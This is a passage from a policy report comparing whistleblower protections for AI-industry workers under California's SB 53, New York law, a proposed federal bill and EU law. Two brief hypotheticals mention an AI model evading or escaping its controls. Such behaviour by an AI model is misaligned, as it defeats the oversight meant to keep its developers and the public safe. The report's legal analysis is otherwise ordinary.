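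Neither tier protects contractors unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a note for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats this as a real possibility, citing California's broad definitions of an employee and rules that can make two businesses jointly responsible for one worker. It suggests that AI developers check their contractors' practices as well as their own. Staff of an outside evaluator such as METR would find it much harder to argue that they are a developer's employees. LawAI notes that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation even for helping a government investigation.

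The chapter does not mention former employees either. It forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2024 could not lawfully stop someone still on staff from reporting to the Attorney General. It is unclear whether that person remains a covered employee after leaving. A court could well decide that they do, since an exit agreement has most of its effect after the signer leaves.

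### Where a danger report can go

A covered employee may report a danger to the state Attorney General but not to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports and summaries of internal risk. That office would be well placed to compare an employee's account with the company's. LawAI calls it unusual to send employee and company reports to separate offices. An employee who can describe the same facts as a violation of law may report to either office.

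The act does not define "federal authority". LawAI doubts whether the phrase includes a member of Congress, as does Sophie Luskin, who studies AI regulation at Princeton, in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). This matters because members of Congress asked OpenAI the most detailed questions after the Hugging Face attack, and an employee who answered them privately might have had no protection. Luskin also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this makes little practical difference because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Neither tier covers a report to a journalist or to the public, even if the danger is immediate.

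SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the office keeps the caller's identity and information confidential, according to Tofigh Law's guide to the Labor Code. LawAI overlooks this hotline when it complains that the external channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality. However, the Attorney General may pass employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the list does not include the risk to the employee.

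SB 53 improves on the older law, section 1102.5, in its treatment of trade secrets, though its critics have mostly overlooked this. Section 1107.1, which contains the new protections, has no trade-secret exception like the one in section 1102.5. Lawmakers evidently expected reports to include trade secrets, since they exempted the reports from public-records requests and told the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before sharing them. A covered employee can therefore attach evidence to a report with more confidence than other staff can. Some risk remains because the federal immunity from trade-secret claims covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company might still sue under federal law over a report of a danger that breaks no law, but the lawsuit would look much like retaliation.

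### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

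The quarterly rule addresses part of the problem Aschenbrenner faced. He says he got an official warning after sending his memo to board members. A report made through the channel reaches the board without the employee having to bypass managers. But it might take three months to get there, and a company can release several models in that time.

LawAI doubts that the channel will always be anonymous in practice. The act does not bar a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a few safety staff can use the channel. The act also requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. A company could put the process under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might later be the subject of a report.

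An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel but must have reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Suppose a safety researcher sincerely believes a colleague's rumour that a new model can evade its controls, and reports it through the channel, as the act allows. If the company identifies her and fires her, a court may find that the rumour was not reasonable cause, and then she has no claim under the chapter. The lower standard makes sense for a channel meant to catch problems early, when the evidence is thin. But the act could easily have protected everyone who used the channel properly, and its failure to do so will discourage those early reports.

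### Proof, court orders and money

Section 1107.1 takes its contributing-factor test from the older law. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute that shows how much this matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Under the contributing-factor test, the timing would have helped her show that her objections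 contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would then have had to prove its own reason to a high standard.

But she would first have needed to make a disclosure that the act protects. Harm to children from a chatbot is not one of the act's three kinds of catastrophic risk. Such harm would also tend to happen to one child at a time, and LawAI points out that even hundreds of deaths may fall outside the definition if they do not arise from a single incident. Unless the launch was illegal, neither tier would have covered her objections.

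An employee who qualifies can ask a court for a temporary order while the case is pending, such as one that stops or reverses a dismissal. The court must issue an appropriate order if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding what is fair, it must consider whether other employees would be frightened out of reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline the employee for something unrelated. Lawsuits over dismissals can take years, so an early order may be worth more to an employee than damages at the end. LawAI notes that similar orders are available to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

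The chapter authorises legal fees and states that its remedies add to those in other California laws, but it does not mention back pay or damages. Luskin expects this to cause litigation. Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers and has no reason to exaggerate employees' rights, says that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. A court will probably read the act the same way.

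The state fine for retaliation is harder to defend because it is usually at most $10,000, while the fine for other violations of SB 53 can reach $1 million. A company could therefore be fined a hundredth as much for firing the person who discovered that a required document was missing as for failing to publish it. The $10,000 fine may not even apply to retaliation over danger reports, because it comes from section 1102.5 and SB 53 did not repeat it in the new chapter.

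SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies when a company breaches its own published framework. If the framework includes a promise not to retaliate against staff who report safety problems, breaking that promise violates SB 53, and the Attorney General could seek the penalty. A company could therefore increase its liability unintentionally by including such a promise, and a cautious company lawyer might keep it in a separate policy.

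### Sixty deaths, forty deaths and a contractor

The San Francisco evaluator in the earlier example lost her job after warning the Attorney General that a newly released model could correct an amateur's mistakes in making a biological weapon. Under the law before 2026, she had no claim, because the release was legal. Whether she has one now depends on the terms of her employment and on how many people she thinks one attack would kill.

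An employee who foresees 60 deaths is a covered employee if her job is to assess models for dangerous abilities. The act's list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, a single attack could kill more than 50 people, and her test results give her reasonable cause to believe that the model poses this risk. She may report it to the Attorney General. The company's best reply might be that the model only repeats what anyone can look up, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form. But a model, unlike a textbook, can point out its user's mistakes. She should win unless the company can prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

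Now suppose the model helps only with a weaker weapon, which the employee thinks would kill about 40 people. On its face, her report fails on the second question. LawAI observes that even a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough.

She has some ways around this. The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that killed 40 people and badly injured 20 would meet it. The act also requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties, and someone whose best guess is 40 can reasonably think that 60 is a real possibility. She could also look for a violation, because if the company's framework had promised to hold back any model that gives this kind of help, the release was illegal regardless of the number of deaths.

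A good lawyer might therefore be able to show that she meets the threshold, but she has to decide whether to write the letter before any court has ruled on these arguments. The rule also favors vague estimates, since an evaluator who carefully writes "about 40" in her report is worse off than a colleague who writes "dozens, perhaps hundreds" about the same test.

**A contractor who foresees 60 deaths** runs the same test as the employee and gives the Attorney General the same information in her letter, but she works for herself on a six-month contract. Her claim fails because she is not a covered employee, and the company can end her contract as soon as it learns what she did. She is also more exposed to a lawsuit than the employee. The act's ban on contracts that prevent reporting protects only covered employees, and the federal trade-secret immunity extends to contractors but requires a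 suspected violation of law.

### The case for a narrow law

Early drafts of the act protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the act passed, limited protection to safety staff, according to San Francisco Public Press. Opponents had objected strongly to the early version in letters to the Legislature. Wiener said he could not remember the details of the changes, and his office did not say who had asked for them.

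Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at the policy group Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He told San Francisco Public Press that companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly. In his view, the law had to balance protecting the public against the companies' legitimate interest in their secrets.

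Reasonable concern about secrets justifies limiting who may receive a report, which the act already does, but it doesn't justify excluding contractors. A contractor's letter to the Attorney General exposes no more than an employee's, and both are exempt from public-records requests. Companies also already trust contractors with their most sensitive tests.

Gandhi's worry about unfair use is better founded. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a danger report to protect their job, and the company would have to meet the "clear and convincing" standard to dismiss them. This will happen more often as the act covers more people. However, any employee can already do the same under section 1102.5 by alleging a violation of law, and both kinds of report require reasonable cause. Excluding most staff from the danger tier therefore saves companies from relatively few bad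 claims.

LawAI says one advantage of the restriction is that people who work on critical incidents are likely to send better-informed reports. This is true of a test for biological weapons, which a salesperson could not interpret, but less true when a model escapes its controls, because a network engineer might well notice first. The expert panel that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended protecting all employees, as well as contractors and third parties.

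Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he knew of no earlier law protecting reports of unsafe but legal practices. The outlet cited several. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect workers who report safety hazards, as does California's health care law, and these laws also cover contractors. AI companies can fairly answer that a faulty brake is easier to identify than a model that might one day help a terrorist. That is a good reason to require reasonable grounds for a report, as SB 53 does, but it does not explain the threshold of 50 casualties, because an exact number makes less sense when a risk is harder to measure.

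Every employee can report a breach of a framework or a misleading safety claim without estimating any deaths, and that will often be the easier case to make. Luskin therefore overstates the problem when she calls the law "all but unusable for whistleblowers". Her criticism is stronger for the danger tier, where a company's lawyers could contest almost every term in the definition.

LawAI raises a problem that broader coverage would not solve, which is that SB 53 makes nobody responsible for acting on an employee's warning. The law gives the evaluator who foresees 60 deaths a reasonable chance of keeping her job. But even if she wins her case, the model may still be on sale, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General could forward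 her report to the Legislature or to federal officials, who might act on it.

### New York's section 740

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, took its present form in January 2022. The full text appears in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. Its answers to the five questions differ from California's in several ways:

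1. It protects employees, former employees and people who work as independent contractors, provided they are not employers themselves.
2. They may report a violation of any law, or an activity, policy or practice that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".
3. They may go to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress, state legislatures, courts, regulators and the police, as well as individual legislators and their staff.
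4. They need a reasonable belief.
5. They can sue within two years, before a jury, for reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000. If the employer acted wilfully or maliciously, the court can add punitive damages.

All three people in the San Francisco example would have a good claim if they worked in New York. The section sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. The contractor qualifies as long as she has no employees of her own. The dismissed OpenAI executive might have had a claim under a law like this if she reasonably believed that the launch endangered children. METR would still have no claim, because an organisation is not an independent contractor under the section and METR's staff do not work under the AI company's control.

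Section 740 is weaker than California's law in two respects. First, an employer has a defence if it acted for reasons other than the report, and the section does not require "clear and convincing" evidence of those reasons. Second, a court can order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

The New York section also requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, a danger to a child, and cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. California has no such rule. The evaluator had reported to her manager first, so the rule would not be a problem for her. But it could easily leave someone who is afraid of their manager unprotected,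 especially when the danger is grave but still some months away.

Few of the people who might need New York's section 740 can rely on it. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco cannot choose New York's law just because it is more generous than California's.

### What became of the RAISE Act's whistleblower clause

New York also has a law on advanced AI models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. She signed the amended, final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It borrows most of SB 53's definitions and its rules on frameworks, but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. Penalties can reach $1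 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An early version of New York's RAISE bill protected employees who reported dangers, though it did not use the word "whistleblower". Whistleblowers Blog's *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described its provisions, including notices to staff, injunctions and penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. In the final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, none of the ten sections deals with employees.

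New York legislators must have dropped the clause on employees by June 2025, before the negotiations over Hochul's amendments. A governor signs the text that the legislature has passed, and the version Hochul first signed has no section on employees, as the list in Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* shows. OpenAI and a political group funded by the technology industry had lobbied her to bring the bill into line with SB 53, San Francisco Public Press reported, and she sent legislators a draft that copied much of the Californian text.

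New York's AI workers lost little by this, because section 740 already provides for notices, injunctions and a $10,000 penalty. The RAISE Act will widen their protection. From January 2027, a developer that ignores its own framework or hides a critical safety incident will be breaking New York law, and section 740 will protect a worker who reasonably believes this has happened. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits over violations of the Act, but a worker who suffers retaliation can sue under section 740. New York still has nothing like SB 53's anonymous internal channel, with its monthly updates and reports to the board.

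### The first year of SB 53's protections

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 seems to have become public in 2026. This is weak evidence about how many employees have used the section, because reports to the Attorney General are confidential and a successful report might never lead to a dispute. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the question of what protection staff have when they talk to an outside evaluator, who is not on SB 53's list of recipients.

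In September 2026, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert named no company. It mentioned the RAISE Act, New York's data-security law and federal law on computer hacking.

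Workers who respond could find themselves without legal protection in either state. A New Yorker who uses the website without first telling a supervisor may lose the protection of section 740 if the employer finds out, unless an exception applies. In California, section 1102.5 would probably protect an employee who told James about a violation of law, because it covers reports to any government agency. A covered employee who told her about a danger that broke no law would be at greater risk. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities and "the Attorney General", which in a Californian statute means California's, and James is a New York state official.

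Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A state can copy SB 53's rules on frameworks and incidents without its whistleblower chapter, as New York did. Employees may benefit from that omission if the state's general whistleblower law already covers dangers to the public. If the general law covers only illegal acts, it would protect employees who report that a company broke its framework, but not those who report a danger the framework missed.

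The federal government may limit all of these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to challenge state AI regulations in court, as San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. Section 740 should be less vulnerable to such a challenge because it applies to every industry and does not regulate AI specifically.

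## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Workers who report a legal but dangerous practice at an AI company have good protection in New York, narrower protection in California and little in most other states. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a bill in the US Senate, would give them the same protection in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025. His co-sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

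### Security lapses and "AI violations"

The bill protects reports on two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. The lapse doesn't have to be illegal. Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning that spies could steal model weights, made in a 2023 memo about OpenAI's security, would fit this definition. His warning about algorithms fits less clearly, because the definition refers to acquiring a "system". *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) assumes that the definition covers algorithmic secrets too.

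The second subject is an "AI violation", which has two meanings. The first is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, this would include a breach of workplace-safety rules by a team building a model. Because this part of the definition is limited to federal law, an employee could not rely on it to report that a company had violated California's SB 53 by ignoring its safety framework.

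The other kind of AI violation is "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Such a failure doesn't have to break any law. The bill uses the term "AI violation" only to define which reports it protects, and it neither forbids nor punishes the failure itself. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying that law have not required a catastrophe, so the evaluator who foresaw 40 deaths, too few for SB 53, could meet this standard. General fears about where AI is heading are probably not specific enough.

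The bill also has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers both frontier developers and hospitals that use an AI system to choose treatments, but it excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

The U.S. Senate text gives these answers to the five questions:

1. It protects employees and independent contractors, including former ones.
2. They may report an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation.
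3. They may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a boss, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. They may also testify or help in an official investigation.
4. They need a reasonable belief. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the standard as good faith, but a sincere belief without reasonable grounds would not be enough.
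5. They can get their job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs.

Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list of recipients, so an employee who reported a dangerous test result to METR would have no protection. METR's staff would also have no protection against a developer, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes covering anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

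They also want Congress to add state attorneys general to the list of recipients. The existing wording may already include them, because it covers "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", whereas the otherwise similar list in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, specifies a "Federal" one.

Employees could not waive their rights under the bill by contract. A release like OpenAI's from 2024 could not make departing employees give up a retaliation claim, and an employer could not force workers into private arbitration before they sought help from the Labor Department or a court.

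### A complaint from filing to judgment

Suppose the bill were law when the San Francisco evaluator told her manager that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, she writes to her member of Congress, and the company fires her. Her case would go through these steps:

1. She complains to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from the federal law that protects aviation workers, which allows 90 days for a complaint.
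2. The department notifies the company and investigates. The burden of proof also comes from the aviation law, and it is the same contributing-factor test that California uses.
3. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe her, it orders the company to take her back. The company can demand a hearing, but under the aviation law this does not suspend her reinstatement.
4. If the department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she can sue in a federal court and have a jury decide.

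The deadlines in S. 1792 could easily mislead a worker. The bill gives her years to bring a lawsuit, which Gitau and colleagues list among its strengths. But she can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill does not replace the aviation law's 90-day limit for that complaint. Sarbanes-Oxley, which borrows the same procedure, expressly allows 180 days. A worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer before filing a complaint might therefore lose her claim.

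Gitau and colleagues also ask Congress to authorize court orders that protect a worker while her case is pending. The early reinstatement in the third step already provides some of this protection, although federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it.

The value of double back pay depends on whether it includes equity. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who was out of work for two years would receive about $2.2 million if back pay included equity, and between $1 million and $1.2 million if it included only cash. She might recover the lost equity as ordinary damages instead, but these would not be doubled, and she would have to prove what the equity was worth. A California court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau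 and colleagues sensibly propose adding equity to the definition of back pay.

### How often similar complaints succeed

The record under Sarbanes-Oxley is discouraging. In 2010, according to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and the Democratic senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. At most 38% of those workers can have succeeded, and the share was probably much lower, because some of the remaining cases would have been withdrawn or still pending.

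The figure is old, and one major cause no longer applies. The department dismissed many of the cases because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to such subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covers the staff of a listed company's contractors.

Sarbanes-Oxley already had the contributing-factor test, which favours workers, but in the early cases it did not help those whom the department thought the law did not cover. The same problem could arise under S. 1792, which ties protection to whoever pays the worker. An AI company that hired its testers through another firm could argue that the law did not cover them.

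### What is an appropriate response?

The bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, but not reports of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that workers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. A company could also defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

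The first argument is overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on each point. The San Francisco evaluator would have one, since her company read her report and changed nothing. Her case would be harder if the company had added a filter she thought users could get around in an afternoon. She might then need to test the filter before she wrote to anyone. The bill does not define "appropriate", so a court might compare the company with other careful developers or accept any decision managers made in good faith.

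Timing may be a bigger problem. When an evaluator first tells her manager that a model is dangerous, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there is no failure for her to report. If the manager fired her on the spot, the company could argue that she had reported a danger and not an AI violation. A court would probably resist that argument, since firing her is hardly an appropriate response, but that failure would have come after her report. Someone who goes straight to Congress has the same problem. In effect, the wording encourages workers to report internally and wait. New York's law does so explicitly, but it has an exception for emergencies, which S. 1792 lacks. Deleting the wording, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would solve this problem too.

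### Could officials judge the report?

Labor Department officials would have to decide only whether the worker reasonably thought a model was dangerous, not whether it was. That is easier, but they would still need some technical knowledge, for example to tell whether a model had given real help with a weapon or had repeated a textbook. In aviation cases, the department must notify the Federal Aviation Administration, which understands aircraft. S. 1792 drops that requirement and does not involve an agency that understands AI. If the case reached a jury, both sides could call experts, and the company would have to pay for the worker's experts if she won.

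The recipients of the original warning might struggle more. The bill protects a report to "the appropriate regulatory official", but Congress has not made any agency generally responsible for AI safety. A government body that tests models but doesn't make rules might be the best judge of an evaluation report, yet it might not count as "regulatory". The bill clearly protects reports to members of Congress, but few of their offices could assess one. The bill also does not require any recipient to act on a report.

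### Is copying confidential files a "lawful act"?

The bill forbids punishment only for a "lawful act" done in providing information. Describing a test result to Congress should qualify even if the worker has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because no contract can waive the bill's protection. Sending the confidential test report itself is riskier, because the company could claim that the worker stole a trade secret and so acted unlawfully.

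The existing federal immunity for trade secrets would not clearly protect an employee who attaches documents to a report that her company failed to respond to a danger, because that failure is a violation of law only under the bill's own definition. She would be much safer attaching documents to a report of a federal crime.

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects only lawful acts. In disputes over documents whistleblowers took, courts have often looked at how the worker got them, how many she took and whether she needed them for her complaint. By those standards, she could defend sending one report she wrote herself far more easily than copying a whole archive of tests. Copying the model's weights to prove they were badly guarded would be very hard to defend.

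Grassley said in an interview excerpted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* that the legislation "isn't about upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality". A company's lawyers would surely quote this, though courts give little weight to what a bill's sponsor tells an interviewer. Congress could settle the matter by extending the trade-secret immunity to every report the bill protects.

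### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue mainly that the government cannot manage risks it doesn't know about. Senator Coons expressed concern that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators and independent researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025). Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, urged the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee to support the bill in June 2025, according to Senator Grassley's office. They argued that insiders had often been the first to reveal conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

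Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would burden companies very little. It would only require them to refrain from punishing whistleblowers, not to run tests, file reports or delay products. They also note that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, which suggests that insiders are useful even in a heavily regulated industry. The comparison is imperfect because S. 1792 offers no rewards like the SEC's, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* acknowledges.

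The bill is also fairly conventional. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, compares it with the protections in federal laws on food safety and money laundering. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the bill, but the comparison is fair.

Most published criticism comes from people who want a stronger bill. On the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Bullock saw no real downside to the bill and said that at most it "doesn't go far enough". Sayidali and colleagues think it would help too late, because it would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower but would not punish the company for writing one that frightens people into silence. They cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report as finding that broad agreements deter people from reporting even when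 the agreements are unenforceable. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers already addresses this problem in securities law, and Congress could copy it.

Gitau and colleagues raise two further problems:

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so if they lose their job, they could also lose the right to stay in the country. Double back pay several years later would do little to make up for that. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

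**Going public.** They would protect a worker who went public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees can already have protection for telling the press about a danger if the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some flights. But an AI company, unlike the government in that case, has competitors who could profit from a disclosure.

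The better objections a company could raise concern secrecy and vagueness. Bullock and Arnold accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors, but think the limited list of recipients prevents this. That list, however, includes every member of Congress. A report on a security vulnerability might explain how to steal a model's weights, and the bill has no rules on how a congressional office should store it. Companies could also fairly complain that they can't know in advance what response a court will consider appropriate. Both supporters of the bill and employers therefore have an interest in clearer wording.

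### The bill's progress and the reaction to Coxon

S. 1792 has made little progress despite support in both parties. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it and its House companion as "Introduced" on 16 June 2026, 13 months after Grassley introduced the Senate bill. Neither bill appears to have advanced since.

That month, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. The amendment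 can become law this year only if it is in the final text that both chambers approve.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September gave AI legislation new momentum. Within days, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were soon discussing requiring AI companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) describes a letter in which House members from both parties urged a swift response to recent "warning shots".

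A federal duty to take reasonable precautions would help whistleblowers even if the statute that created it never mentioned them. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report violations of state or federal law, so it would protect an employee who reported a company for failing to take those precautions.

But the bill faced obstacles. President Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*), and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, warned that legislation might not come quickly. In late October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect the company's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*), but their letter could not give those employees any legal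 rights.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Grassley or another member could introduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would have to start again in committee.

### Rival federal bills and state law

S. 1792 contains no clause overriding state law, so a Californian could use it alongside SB 53 and section 1102.5. Some broader federal proposals would take away state protections.

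In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes this as a freeze on state laws about AI development. It also reports that the 269-page draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger.

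Such a freeze could suspend SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which applies only to frontier developers. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive because they cover every industry, but they would protect fewer reports. If Congress suspended SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, an employee who reported that a developer had not followed its framework might no longer be reporting a violation of any law. Section 740 would still protect New Yorkers who reported a danger.

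Whistleblower groups seem to have recognized this risk early. In December 2025, a coalition of them wrote to support Grassley's bill and to oppose any federal override of state law.

Democrats put forward two other proposals on the same day in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*: a Senate framework for catastrophic risks and a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. These plaintiffs would often need evidence from inside the company, but S. 1792 would not protect an employee who gave it to the plaintiffs' lawyers, because it covers only government investigations and legal actions.

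Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The effect on employees depends largely on whether the new wording overrides state rules on retaliation as well as those on AI models. If the bill overrode SB 53's whistleblower chapter without an equivalent federal protection, safety staff in California would lose their right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

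## Whistleblower protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has had a single standard of protection for AI workers since August 2026, while the bills in Congress that would create one for the United States have not passed. The EU standard protects contractors and evaluation firms, and sometimes covers disclosures to newspapers, but the report must generally concern a breach of EU law. The United Kingdom protects fewer kinds of worker, but those workers can report a danger to health or safety even if it breaks no law.

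### How the Whistleblower Directive came to cover the AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Each member state must pass its own law to carry out the directive, so a worker in Berlin relies on a German statute.

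The Directive's list doesn't mention AI, because the EU adopted its AI Act only in 2024. Article 87 of the Act, which appears in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

A week earlier, the EU had amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did not change Article 87 or the date it took effect. But it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, so employees have fewer breaches to report for now. The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which matter most at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, have applied since August 2025.

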